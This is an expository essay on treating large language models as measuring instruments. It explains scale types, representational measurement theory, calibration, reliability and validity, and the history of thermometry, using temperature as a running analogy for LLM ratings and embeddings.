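# When a text model can serve as a measuring instrument: preserving the structure of what is measured

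## What an instrument is, and how a text model can serve as one

A measuring instrument is anything whose readings people use to learn the state of something else. When a thermometer shows 21 °C, for example, someone in the room learns how warm the air is. Researchers now use text models in the same way. A text model is a program that has picked up statistical regularities from a large body of writing; the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots are the best-known kind. A researcher might give an LLM a letter that a citizen sent to a public consultation, ask how worried the writer is on a scale from 0 to 5, and get back a 4.

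The 4 looks much like the 21 and may well go into a spreadsheet and a regression in the same way, but using it that way needs justification, as it has for other new kinds of instrument. In *The Differential Meaning of Models*, Stine and Deitrick (2025) recall that the telescope and the electron microscope each needed new theory about what the device measured and which claims its measurements could support. They take this point from *Large Language models are stochastic measuring devices*, a forthcoming chapter by the philosopher Fintan Mallory, and argue that text models need such a theory too.

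### The vocabulary of measurement

The *state* is the condition someone wants to know about, in this case how warm the air is in a certain spot at a certain moment. *Measurement of Temperature*, a chapter in the World Meteorological Organization's guide to weather measurement, describes temperature as characterising the average energy of the random motion of molecules. The *reading* is what one takes from the instrument, such as a number on a display. An ordinary thermometer sits in contact with the air until the two reach, ideally, the same temperature. Some property of the thermometer changes as it warms, perhaps the volume of a liquid or the electrical resistance of a platinum wire, and the observer reads off that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* therefore separates the reading, or indication, which is a fact about the device, from the measurement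 outcome, which is a claim about the object. Getting from the indication to the outcome requires assumptions about the instrument, its surroundings and the object itself.

*Calibration* supplies part of the bridge. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, or JCGM, defines it as an operation in two steps. One exposes the instrument to states whose values one already knows and records what it shows; then one uses that relation to get from a later indication to a value. For a thermometer the known state may be a bath of melting ice, which at ordinary atmospheric pressures stays within about a thousandth of a degree of 0 °C. (In machine learning "calibration" often means something else, a match between a model's stated confidence and the frequency with which it is right.)

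The *construct* is the quantity that a researcher means to capture. At a weather station, it is the temperature of the air, not of the thermometer's glass. For text, *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives novelty, creativity and bias as examples. Researchers can check a thermometer in melting ice, but they have no such reference for any of these constructs.

A reading has *reliability* if repeated readings of the same state agree, and *validity* if it reflects the intended construct. A thermometer in the sun shows that a reading can be reliable and still invalid. Sunlight hardly warms the air it passes through, but the thermometer absorbs the light and grows hotter than the surrounding air. According to WMO, the difference can reach 25 K (equivalent to a difference of 25 °C) with ordinary instruments in extremely unfavourable conditions. If sun and wind hold steady, ten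 readings over ten minutes will agree, and so will those from a second thermometer of the same make beside it, because they all share the error. The readings do reflect the thermometer's own temperature, but they are invalid as measurements of air temperature.

Sunlight is a *nuisance factor* here, meaning something other than the construct that changes the reading. Weather services put the thermometer inside a screen to keep the sun off, but errors of up to 5 K may remain, according to the International Organization for Standardization's standard for testing such screens (ISO, 2007). ISO adds that there is no recognised reference system for the true air temperature, so testers have to judge screens by what they know about the nuisance factor. Radiation tends to make readings in any screen too warm by day and too cool by night. If one design gives cooler readings by day and warmer ones by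 night than another, it is therefore probably closer to the true air temperature.

Ratings of text can also be reliable without being valid. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), an LLM rated consultation submissions in five independent passes. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the texts rather than from differences between passes, was between 0.994 and 0.996. This very high reliability does not establish validity. A prompt that asks whether a text mentions AI safety, to use the paper's example, may not measure how concerned the author is about AI safety, even if the model identifies every mention correctly on every pass. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) points out that human coders can also agree with one another on the wrong thing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) distinguishes three kinds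 of agreement: between repeated samples from one model with one prompt, between prompts, and between models. High agreement between repeated samples does not guarantee the other two.

### Stevens's four types of scale

Even when a reading is reliable and valid, some arithmetic on it may be meaningless. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured. The members debated for seven years, using a scale of loudness as their test case, and did not reach agreement. Stevens (1946), who had helped create the loudness scale, replied to them in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He thought they really disagreed about what "measurement" meant. He defined it broadly as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, with different rules producing different types of scale.

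Stevens distinguished the types of scale by the ways one can change all the numbers on a scale and still have it serve its purpose. For example, multiplying every length in inches by 2.54 converts it to centimetres and loses nothing. Such a change is now called an *admissible transformation* (*Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, 1996).

| Scale | What the numbers express | Admissible transformations | Example |
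|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | The above, and order | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | The above, and equality of differences | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius, Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | The above, and equality of ratios | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length, kelvin |

Temperature illustrates the last two rows. Fahrenheit values come from Celsius values by the formula F = (9/5)C + 32, which has the interval form ax + b. Three objects at 30, 40 and 60 °C are at 86, 104 and 140 °F. The hottest object's temperature is twice the coolest's in Celsius, but only about 1.63 times the coolest's in Fahrenheit. The ratio depends on the scale because the formula adds 32 to account for the scales' different zeros, which are set by convention.

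Differences fare better. The step from 30 to 40 °C is 10 degrees and the step from 40 to 60 °C is 20, twice as large. In Fahrenheit the two steps are 18 and 36 degrees, and the larger is again twice the smaller. The constant b drops out when one subtracts, and the multiplier a drops out when one divides:

[(ax₃ + b) − (ax₂ + b)] / [(ax₂ + b) − (ax₁ + b)] = (x₃ − x₂) / (x₂ − x₁)

Temperature ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin scale because it starts at absolute zero. The hottest object is at 333.15 K and the coolest at 303.15 K, a ratio of about 1.1.

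Ordinal scales permit much less. If an LLM rates two letters from one town 0 and 9 for worry, and two letters from another town 4 and 4, the first town has the higher mean, 4.5 against 4. Taking the square root of every rating preserves the order of the letters but changes the means to 1.5 and 2, so the second town now has the higher mean. If the ratings express only order, the data don't determine which town is more worried on average.

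Ratings may express only order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 are equal increases in strength of opinion. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), in which an LLM scores people's overall experience from 0 to 10 based on what they wrote, raises the same doubt about what it means to ask a model for a 6 rather than a 7. Models that score one text at a time also tend to avoid the ends of the scale, which is another reason to doubt that the steps are equal.

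Stevens wrote that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that, strictly, nobody should compute means or standard deviations on them. He tolerated the practice because it often gave fruitful results, but he asked for caution with the conclusions. The same caution seems about right for ratings from models.

### How a text model turns words into numbers

The simplest way to turn text into numbers is to count words. Stine and Deitrick use the example of a table with a row for each document and a column for each word. Each cell holds the number of times that word occurs in that document. Each row is then a *vector*, an ordered list of numbers that one can treat as the coordinates of a point. If the only columns are "hot" and "cold", a document that contains "hot" twice and "cold" once becomes (2, 1).

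To compare two vectors u and v, researchers commonly use *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A longer document with the same mix of words, (4, 2), scores 1 against (2, 1), because the similarity depends only on direction. A document with the proportions reversed, (1, 2), scores 4/5, or 0.8. Cosine distance is usually 1 minus the similarity.

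An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, often thousands of numbers long, for every token in the vocabulary. Training starts with random numbers in the table and the rest of the network, then adjusts them a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in real text. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors.

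The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, mixing in information from other positions in the text. The token "bank" starts with the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank", but a few layers later the two vectors differ because the surrounding words differ. The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*. The model uses the activations in the last layer to compute a probability for every token that might come next. A chatbot writes by picking one token at a time according to these probabilities.

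An *embedding* is the vector that a model assigns to a word or a text. For a single word, it may be the entry in the look-up table. For a whole text, one common method averages the final activations over all positions, and another takes them at one designated position. The two methods generally give different vectors for the same text.

### Where to take the reading

The easiest way to take a reading is to prompt the model for a label or a rating and record its written reply. A more refined method averages the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If a model gives probability 0.2 to "5", 0.5 to "6" and 0.3 to "7", the most likely answer is 6, while the weighted average is 6.1. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* cites work in which this averaging corrected part of the distortion in ratings. It helped less with larger models, which put so much probability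 on one number that the average stayed close to that number.

A researcher can also compare embeddings instead of asking the model for an answer. Some have used the distance between a new scientific paper and earlier ones to measure the new paper's novelty. A large distance may reflect a new idea, but Li and colleagues warn that it may instead reflect only a shift in vocabulary. The type of scale is also unclear. The formula for cosine similarity doesn't imply that a pair of texts at 0.8 is twice as alike as a pair at 0.4, or that the steps from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.8 are equal increases in likeness.

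Activations are long lists of unlabeled numbers. To read a chosen quantity from them, a researcher trains a *probe*, a small model that predicts the quantity from another model's activations. For latitude, the researcher gives the model the names of many cities, records the activations at one layer as a vector h for each city, and fits a formula such as ŷ = w · h + b, choosing the weights w and the constant b so that ŷ comes as close as possible to the true latitudes. The researcher then tests the probe on cities that weren't used in the fitting. If it does well on those too, latitude can be recovered from the activations. Calibrating a thermometer works in much the same way, using known temperatures first and unknown ones afterwards. But a probe may have thousands of adjustable weights, while a thermometer's scale has only two or three points to set, and the extra freedom makes it easier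 to find a pattern that the model itself doesn't use.

A thermometer touches the air it measures, but an LLM that rates a writer's worry from a letter has access only to the text, so it can measure the worry only if the worry left some trace there. Similarly, a model whose activations yield the latitude of Cairo may have learned about Cairo only from what people wrote about it.

There are five views of what must hold between a model and the thing measured before the model's reading counts as a measurement. On the first, relations among the readings must mirror relations among the states measured, as a thermometer's readings keep the order and spacing of cold, cool and hot air. On the second, a reading counts as a measurement if independent instruments converge on it. On the third, structure inside the model tracks the world only if the model uses that structure to produce its output. Li and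 colleagues hold the fourth view, that a score must first survive tests against rival explanations, such as topic, style and length. Stine and Deitrick hold the fifth, that a text model's reading is an interpretation, which one can understand only by asking what perspective the model brings to the text and how other models would read it.

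## The view that readings must preserve relations among the states measured

The mathematical basis for the first view is the representational theory of measurement, which grew out of the dispute that the British Association's committee failed to settle. The physicist Norman Campbell argued that measurement requires a physical counterpart of addition. Laying two rods end to end adds their lengths, but nobody has found a comparable way to add sensations. Luce and Narens (1981) recall that writers once confined measurement to structures that behave like the addition of real numbers, and to quantities derived from these.

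Like sensations, temperature fails Campbell's test, because pouring water at 20 °C into more water at 20 °C doesn't produce water at 40 °C. According to Luce and Suppes's *Representational Measurement Theory*, the theorists who took up the problem after 1950 kept Campbell's demand for empirical evidence but denied that only addition could provide it. They also disagreed with Stevens, who had accepted any consistent rule for assigning numbers.

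### From "hotter than" to numbers

The theory starts from facts that involve no numbers. Suppose that several cups of water stand on a table and that someone can establish, for any two of them, whether cup a is at least as hot as cup b. Write this as a ≽ b. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a set of things together with observable relations among them an empirical relational system. To measure the cups is to find a function f that gives each cup a number in such a way that

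a ≽ b if and only if f(a) ≥ f(b).

A function of this kind is a *homomorphism*. It maps a relation among cups to a relation among numbers, and it may give two cups the same number if they are equally hot. Anyone with such a function can reason about the numbers and apply the conclusions to the cups.

A *representation theorem* proves that a homomorphism exists whenever the objects satisfy certain conditions, called axioms. A *uniqueness theorem* establishes how any two such homomorphisms can differ.

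For a finite number of cups, order needs only two axioms:

- Transitivity: if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c.
- Connectedness: for any two cups, a ≽ b or b ≽ a, or both.

The proof in Suppes and Zinnes assigns the numbers one cup at a time. The first cup gets 0. If the nth cup is hotter than all the earlier ones, it gets n, and if it is cooler than all of them, it gets −n. A cup that matches an earlier one gets the same number. A cup that falls between two earlier ones gets a fraction between their numbers. Such a fraction always exists, so every cup can be given a number.

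The axioms can turn out to be false, which is what gives the theory its empirical content. If an LLM compares letters two at a time and finds A more worried than B, B more worried than C, and C more worried than A, no assignment of scores can reproduce its judgements. (Infinite collections can cause trouble even when both axioms hold. If one orders all pairs of real numbers by the first number and breaks ties by the second, there are too many steps in the ordering for the real numbers to represent.)

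*Construction of Numerical Functions* states the uniqueness theorem for finite orders without ties, which is that the representation is unique only up to strictly increasing transformations. Three cups could get 1, 2 and 3, or equally well 1, 50 and 51. Facts about order therefore give only an ordinal scale. Length has a stronger scale because rods can be laid end to end. Narens and Luce (1986) explain that any two structure-preserving measures of length differ only by a multiplying factor, so the choice of a unit settles every number.

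### Comparing one difference with another

Temperature has no such operation, so its spacing has to come from somewhere else. Suppes and Zinnes get it from comparisons of differences. They write abDcd when the difference between a and b is no greater than the difference between c and d. Direction counts, so that the difference between a cool state and a hot one is negative. Their seven axioms are as follows:

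1. If abDcd and cdDef, then abDef.
2. Either abDcd or cdDab, or both.
3. If abDcd, then acDbd.
4. If abDcd, then dcDba.
5. Any two states a and b have a midpoint, a state c for which acDcb and cbDac.
6. If a exceeds b by more than c exceeds d, there is a state e strictly between a and b such that a still exceeds e by at least as much as c exceeds d.
7. If a exceeds b, and c exceeds d by at least as much, then some finite number of equal steps leads from d to c, each no larger than the step from b to a.

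Axioms 1 and 2 make differences transitive and connected, as the cups were. Axioms 3 and 4 correspond to simple arithmetic. For temperatures in °C, for example, 30 − 20 is no greater than 60 − 40, and swapping the two middle terms gives another true statement, that 30 − 60 is no greater than 20 − 40. The remaining axioms guarantee a rich enough supply of states. Axiom 7 also rules out differences so large that no number of small steps could cover them.

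If all seven hold, there is a function f such that

abDcd if and only if f(a) − f(b) ≤ f(c) − f(d),

and any other function that does the job has the form αf + β, with α greater than 0. This is the interval scale. Stevens had listed ax + b as the transformation that such a scale permits, and the theorem derives it from observable comparisons. Suppes and Zinnes add that no further axioms about differences could narrow the choice, since every function of this form represents the same comparisons.

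Some observations let us compare two differences. For temperature, mixing equal amounts of water from two cups gives very nearly the midpoint. For preferences, *Axiomatization of Utility* describes a housewife who receives a toaster and a floor waxer and may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice indicates which trade brings the larger gain in value. A researcher could similarly ask readers whether worry increases more from letter A to letter B than from letter C to letter D.

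Axiom 5 requires infinitely many midpoints, but a collection of letters is finite. Suppes and Zinnes therefore offer a finite version that replaces Axioms 5 to 7 with a requirement that neighbouring states be equally spaced. An experimenter can build a standard set of tones this way and then locate other tones between them, as a chemist brackets an unknown weight between known ones. Without equal spacing, the first four axioms no longer guarantee a numerical representation, and no simple finite list of axioms would. In a particular experiment with, say, ten letters, one can still write every observed comparison as an inequality such as x₁ − x₂ ≤ x₃ − x₄ and, as Luce and Suppes point out, use a computer to check whether any set of numbers satisfies them all.

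People who weigh a steak do none of this themselves. They trust that somebody has checked the kitchen scale against a proper measurement of mass. Suppes and Zinnes conclude from this that an instrument's type of scale depends on the measurement it stands in for, not on how its dial looks, a point that matters for ratings. If the comparisons behind mass had established only an order, a dial with two fixed points and evenly spaced marks between them would still give only an order.

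The numbers 0 to 5 on an LLM's rating scale are evenly spaced in this sense. When Suppes and Zinnes wrote, the scores on many psychological tests also corresponded to no established measurement. They didn't dismiss these tests, because a score that predicts success at college can be worth having, but such a score is justified by its predictions. An LLM's rating of worry could also be useful for prediction without preserving any known relation among degrees of worry.

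### The thermometer condition for text models

Stine and Deitrick carry the idea over to text models by way of a thermometer. They suppose that the air in a room was cold, cool and hot at three different times, call these states s₁, s₂ and s₃, and write t(s) for the thermometer's reading. One would reasonably expect that:

- t(s₁) < t(s₂) < t(s₃)
- |t(s₁) − t(s₂)| < |t(s₁) − t(s₃)|
- |t(s₁) − t(s₂)| < |t(s₂) − t(s₃)|

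On their account, a thermometer is useful to the extent that its readings preserve the geometry of the states it measures. They propose thinking of text models the same way, as imposing a geometry on words or documents.

The top line states the order of cold, cool and hot. The middle line follows from that order, because the gap from cold to hot is the sum of the gaps from cold to cool and from cool to hot, so it is larger than either. The bottom line requires cool air to be closer to cold than to hot, which the order doesn't guarantee. The words suggest it, and it is true at 5, 12 and 30 °C, where the gaps are 7 and 18 degrees.

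Take instead three states at 0, 10 and 15 °C, and a faulty thermometer that displays the square of the temperature.

| | Coldest | Middle | Warmest | Lower gap | Upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State (°C) | 0 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Squared reading | 0 | 100 | 225 | 100 | 125 |

The order survives, but the larger gap has become the smaller one. Even the order survives only because no state is below zero. As Suppes and Zinnes note, −5 is less than 4, but its square is greater than the square of 4. Oddly, the faulty thermometer satisfies all three of Stine and Deitrick's inequalities, while an accurate one violates the last, since 10 is not less than 5.

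The last inequality therefore tests a thermometer only if we already know that the middle state is closer to the coldest than to the warmest. In general, one pair of readings must be closer together than another exactly when the corresponding states are. Luce and Suppes call this absolute difference measurement, because it ignores direction, and report that its axioms are considerably more complex than those for signed differences. Other thermometers can show how far apart the states of the air are, but for the worry in three letters, somebody has to establish the spacing before we can use this requirement to test the model.

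### Which inferences need which structure

Whether squaring the readings does any harm depends on what they are for. If both temperatures were above zero, the squared readings still show whether the afternoon was warmer than the morning. Suppes and Zinnes make the point precise by defining a numerical statement as meaningful if its truth stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scale. One can also start from the inference someone wants to draw and ask what the readings must preserve for it to hold.

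| Intended inference | What the readings must preserve | Squared thermometer at 0, 10 and 15 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Two states differ | Distinctness | Works |
| One state exceeds another | Order | Works |
| One gap or average exceeds another | Spacing, as on an interval scale | Can fail |
| These states form a cluster | Neighbourhoods | Fails |
| An unknown state lies between known ones | Order and continuity | Works, with some error |

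The table's rows on differences, order and spacing are based on the scale types in Suppes and Zinnes. The rows on clustering and interpolation extend the same reasoning to two common uses of embeddings.

*Detecting a difference* requires only that different states give different readings, which could be arbitrary codes. A thermometer that rounds to whole degrees can't detect the difference between 20.1 and 20.3 °C. Inferring a difference from the readings also requires that the same state always give the same reading. If an LLM's rating of an unchanged letter varies from pass to pass, a change from 3 to 4 may not reflect any change in the text.

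*Ranking* only requires ratings to be in the right order, so a researcher who wants to find the ten letters out of a thousand that express the most worry can use ratings with very uneven steps.

*Comparing gaps or averages* requires an interval scale. Suppes and Zinnes give as an example the claim that the mean maximum temperature was higher in January than in February. This claim is meaningful in Celsius and Fahrenheit because changing the unit and zero affects both means alike. The claim that two days' maxima add up to more than a third day's is not meaningful. For days at 2, 3 and 6 °C it is false, since 2 + 3 is less than 6, but in Fahrenheit the same days are at 35.6, 37.4 and 42.8, and the claim is true. Both claims involve addition, so whether a claim is meaningful depends on the whole statement and not on whether it uses addition.

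When there are few states, preserving comparisons of gaps restricts the readings slightly less than preserving comparisons of averages. Changing readings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 to 1, 2, 5 and 15 preserves every comparison of gaps, although the change isn't of the form ax + b. It doesn't preserve every comparison of averages. For example, three letters at 1, 1 and 8 average less than three letters at 4 before the change, but more after it. The difference between the two requirements shrinks as the number of states grows. Suppes and Zinnes observe that with twenty or more states and no gap wildly out of proportion, the numbers come close to an interval scale.

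*Clustering* depends on which states are close to each other. Among states at 0, 10 and 15 °C, the natural pair is 10 and 15. Squaring the readings keeps their order but puts 100 closer to 0 than to 225, so a program that looks for two clusters would group the middle state with the wrong neighbour. Preserving order is therefore not enough for clustering, and it isn't always necessary, because a thermometer whose numbers run backwards would still produce the right clusters. Large distances matter less, since a model could exaggerate the distance between letters about hospitals and letters about roads without moving any letter into the wrong group.

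*Interpolation* estimates a state from known states on either side. Suppose someone has calibrated the squared thermometer only at 10 and 15 °C, where it shows 100 and 225, and now sees 150. The order of the readings is enough to place the temperature between 10 and 15 °C. A straight line between the known points gives 12 °C, and the true value is about 12.2 °C. The estimate is close because the readings rise smoothly, and more calibration points would bring it closer. If the display jumped from 120 to 200 at some temperature, 150 would correspond to no state. This problem is worse for embeddings, because a point halfway between the vectors of two letters need not be the vector of any possible letter.

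### Second-order isomorphism

So far each state's reading has been a single number. A text model often supplies a vector of several thousand numbers instead, and it makes little sense to rank the vectors for Cairo and Oslo as hotter or colder. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman faced a similar difficulty with mental images. In 1970 they proposed looking for a *second-order isomorphism*, in which relations among the internal representations match relations among the things represented. A person's representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a trumpet note.

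They tested this with the shapes of fifteen US states. People judged how similar pairs of states were in shape, once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines. The two sets of judgements agreed closely, so people's memories of the shapes seem to have stood in much the same relations to one another as the outlines did, though the experiment revealed nothing about what any single memory was like.

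Stine and Deitrick take a similar view of text models. They take the computational meaning of a set of symbols to be the shape formed by the distances between every pair of symbols, which doesn't depend on the coordinates a model uses. In their wider framework, they compare this shape between models.

To check for a second-order isomorphism, one lists the distances between all pairs of things and the distances between the corresponding readings, then correlates the two lists. With n things there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The three temperatures give distances of 10, 15 and 5, and the squared readings give 100, 225 and 125. The rank correlation between these lists is 0.5, but it would be 1 for an accurate thermometer. The check therefore detects a distortion that comparing only the order of the readings would miss.

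Matching distances establish the shape of an arrangement but not its direction. A thermometer that displays 30 minus the temperature gives 30, 20 and 15 for air at 0, 10 and 15 degrees. The distances between its readings are exactly right, but the warmest air gets the lowest number. Determining the direction requires some outside knowledge, such as which of two states is warmer. A match may also show less than it seems to. Suppes and Zinnes remark that any finite empirical system has the same structure as some numerical system, if one allows sufficiently strange relations among the numbers. They therefore insist on simple and familiar relations. Critics of structural accounts raise the related objection that such correspondences are too easy to find.

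### Error, and relations that nobody has established

The axioms describe perfect comparisons, but real ones are noisy. A listener may find tone a as loud as tone b, and b as loud as c, yet hear a as definitely louder than c. The axioms for order rule this out because they require two tones that each match a third to match each other. If the theory applied only to judges who were never inconsistent in this way, it would apply to few people and probably to few language models.

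Its defenders have answered by building error into the axioms. One approach adds a threshold. In a structure called a semiorder, a is definitely louder than b if and only if

f(a) > f(b) + 1.

Tone values of 1.4, 0.7 and 0 then match the listener's reports, since only 1.4 and 0 differ by more than 1. But the resulting theory is less tidy. Suppes and Zinnes found no simple uniqueness theorem for semiorders, and Luce and Suppes concede that an interval scale with thresholds needs very complicated axioms.

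Another approach uses the probability P(a, b) that a judge picks a over b. The judge's choices can vary between trials and still give an ordering, as long as P(a, c) is at least 1/2 whenever P(a, b) and P(b, c) are. Suppes and Zinnes also take frequencies as evidence about differences. If a judge picks letter A over B in 60% of trials and C over D in 90%, they infer that C and D are further apart than A and B. Jean-Claude Falmagne treated the judge's response as a random quantity whose errors have a median of zero, which leads to axioms about medians that statisticians can test.

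I would be easy to collect such frequencies from an LLM, but they need care.

A judge's variability can depend on the other options. Luce and Suppes describe experiments in which people had to identify which of several signals they had received. The estimated spread of a person's impressions was about three times as large with seven possible signals as with two. Similarly, if we infer the gap between two letters from how often a judge confuses them, the inferred gap might change with the other letters in the set.

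The other objection is that the theory starts from relations such as "hotter than" that someone must already have established, and leaves out most of what happens in an experiment. Luce and Suppes accept that an empirical structure drastically reduces the experiment, omitting the lighting, the instructions and the absence of sudden noises, but they defend this reduction as a way to isolate the data that bear on the measurement. For Suppes and Zinnes, making the underlying relations explicit is one way to clarify what a doubtful scale measures.

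Defenders can also reply that the theory requires less than it seems to. In 1964 Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that judgements of order can yield an interval scale without any direct comparison of differences, if two factors contribute to what is being judged. Suppose that the worry in a letter depends on how severe a harm the writer expects and how likely the writer thinks it is. Write (a, x) for a letter with severity a and likelihood x. The ranking of severities must be the same at every likelihood, and the ranking of likelihoods must be the same at every severity. In addition, if (a, z) contains as much worry as (c, y), and (c, x) as much as (b, z), then (a, x) must contain as much as (b, y). This follows if worry is a sum of two contributions, because adding the two equations makes c and z cancel. Given these conditions and some technical ones about the available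 levels of each factor, both factors can be measured on interval scales.

This answers the complaint that nobody can observe differences in worry, but somebody must still observe worry itself. The conditions can be tested only if readers agree well enough on which letters are more worried, and their judgements might fail the test. Luce and Suppes found hardly any results of this kind, even in the long-established field of ability testing. The theory specifies what evidence would justify an interval scale for the novelty of a paper or the worry in a letter, but most of that evidence has yet to be collected.

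## The view that a measurement is what independent instruments agree on

Readings can preserve only those relations among states that someone has established, and nobody could establish the relations among temperatures precisely without a thermometer. Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes the resulting circle, in which testing a thermometer requires known temperatures, but knowing them requires a thermometer that has already passed a test.

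*Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Chang's book, describes the problem of measuring a quantity X, such as temperature, that we can't observe directly. We infer X from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury, using a law X = f(Y). But to check that f has the right form, we would need to compare values of Y with values of X, which we can only get by using f. A researcher who wants to check an LLM's ratings of worry has the same problem.

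On the second view, we should compare instruments with one another. If instruments built differently give the same reading for the same state, that reading probably reflects the state rather than a quirk of one instrument.

### What fixed points settle

A *fixed point* is a phenomenon that always occurs at the same temperature, so people can use it to mark their thermometers alike. According to NYU, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman graduated thermometers by his own standards. Boiling water was an obvious candidate for a shared standard, but according to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the best thermometers of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Air pressure explained part of the difference. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc found that dissolved air also mattered. He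 spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive the air out, and at normal pressure this water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled, explosively. The temperature of steam at standard pressure proved more reliable than that of the boiling water.

Even good fixed points settle only two readings. NYU gives Chang's comparison of three thermometers whose makers had set all of them to 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water:

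| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three columns rise together, so these thermometers agree about which state is hotter, but they disagree about spacing. Four equal steps on the mercury thermometer correspond to steps of 5, 21, 31 and 43 on the water thermometer, and the fixed points give no reason to prefer either spacing.

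De Luc tried to decide between the liquids by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and comparing each thermometer's reading with the temperature he calculated for the mixture. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, a mixture calculated to be at 40 gave 38.6 on the mercury thermometer, 33.7 on the alcohol one and 19.2 on the water one, so mercury came closest. But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. The chemist John Dalton rejected this assumption, and testing it would have required a trustworthy thermometer.

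### Regnault's test

Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist working in the 1840s, asked for less. He didn't try to show that any thermometer was correct. He required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other when he varied how they were made, a property he called comparability. For mercury he varied the glass. The thermometers agreed at 100 °C and drifted apart above it. NYU reproduces his results, including these, in °C:

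| Thermometer | First bath | Second bath | Third bath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 150 | 250 | 350 |
| Mercury in crystal | 150.40 | 253.00 | 360.50 |
| Mercury in ordinary glass | 149.80 | 250.05 | 354.00 |
| Mercury in green glass | 150.30 | 251.85 | – |
| Mercury in Swedish glass | 150.15 | 251.44 | – |

Two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees at the highest temperature because of their glass. He also compared two air thermometers containing air at different densities, one filled to a pressure of about 763 mm of mercury at 0 °C and the other to about 583 mm. They never differed by more than 0.29 degrees up to about 340 °C.

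The inference assumes that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. So if two thermometers give different readings for the same bath of oil, at least one of them is wrong. The test's advantage over De Luc's is that it needs almost no theory of heat. Regnault used a mercury thermometer inside his air apparatus to correct for the air in some thin tubes, but the amount of air was small, and the test applied to the final readings however he had obtained them.

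Regnault had good reason to replace mercury with air as the standard at high temperatures. But as NYU points out, he didn't show that air expands in proportion to temperature. Two air thermometers could agree perfectly while both stretched the scale in the same place. His test might also have failed to identify a standard, because several types of thermometer could each have passed and still have differed from one another, or none might have passed.

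The outcome also depends on how broadly one defines a type of thermometer. When Regnault compared an air thermometer with one containing a different gas (sulfuric acid, in NYU's table), their readings differed by 2.95 degrees at about 320 °C. So air thermometers pass his test as a type, but gas thermometers do much worse. One can always vary something else, and Granados Mateo stresses that scientists had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

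They did build on it, through a process Chang calls *epistemic iteration*, in which investigators start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to learn more, and then use what they learned to correct it. For example, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers. None of these instruments was beyond doubt, but their readings converged on about −40 °C. Later in the century, William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) defined an absolute scale from the theory of heat, and his work with James Joule connected that scale to actual gas thermometers. This supplied the theoretical support that Regnault's test had done without.

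### Why agreement counts as evidence

One explanation comes from *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a post by a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Fire makes things feel hot, and warming melts ice and makes liquids expand. Each of these effects has many causes, but their occurring together suggests a common cause. Measures that agree without being designed to are probably responding to that cause.

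According to a footnote in the post, instruments that agree may instead be responding to separate properties that happen to go together in the cases examined so far. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the instruments differ more in design and the range of cases is wider. For example, five LLMs that give similar worry ratings to letters from one town might all be responding to length, if worried people there write longer letters. Ratings of letters from a town where worried people write shorter letters would show whether the LLMs were responding to worry or to length.

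Instruments can also agree because they share an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that convergence among inaccurate measurements need not indicate truth, since averaging won't remove a common bias. Two thermometers in the sun have this problem. Some researchers find that large language models converge as they grow, but these models might also share errors because much of their training text is the same.

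### Calibration as a model of the instrument

Finding an error that instruments share requires some knowledge of how they work. Eran Tal's *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (2013) describes an approach that makes this knowledge part of measurement. On this approach, calibration produces a function that relates the possible values of the quantity, the possible indications of the device, and the values of outside influences. Finding this function requires modelling the device, the object and the surroundings, and different models give different outcomes from the same indication.

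Suppose one thermometer shows 27 °C in the sun and another shows 24 °C in the shade. If, according to our model of the first thermometer, sunlight of this strength adds 4 degrees to its reading, the air around it is at 23 °C, and the place with the higher reading is the cooler one. *Notes on A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement* (2022), a reader's commentary on Tal, records his point that outcomes need not preserve even the order of the indications. Order still matters, but we should look for it in the corrected values, not the displayed numbers.

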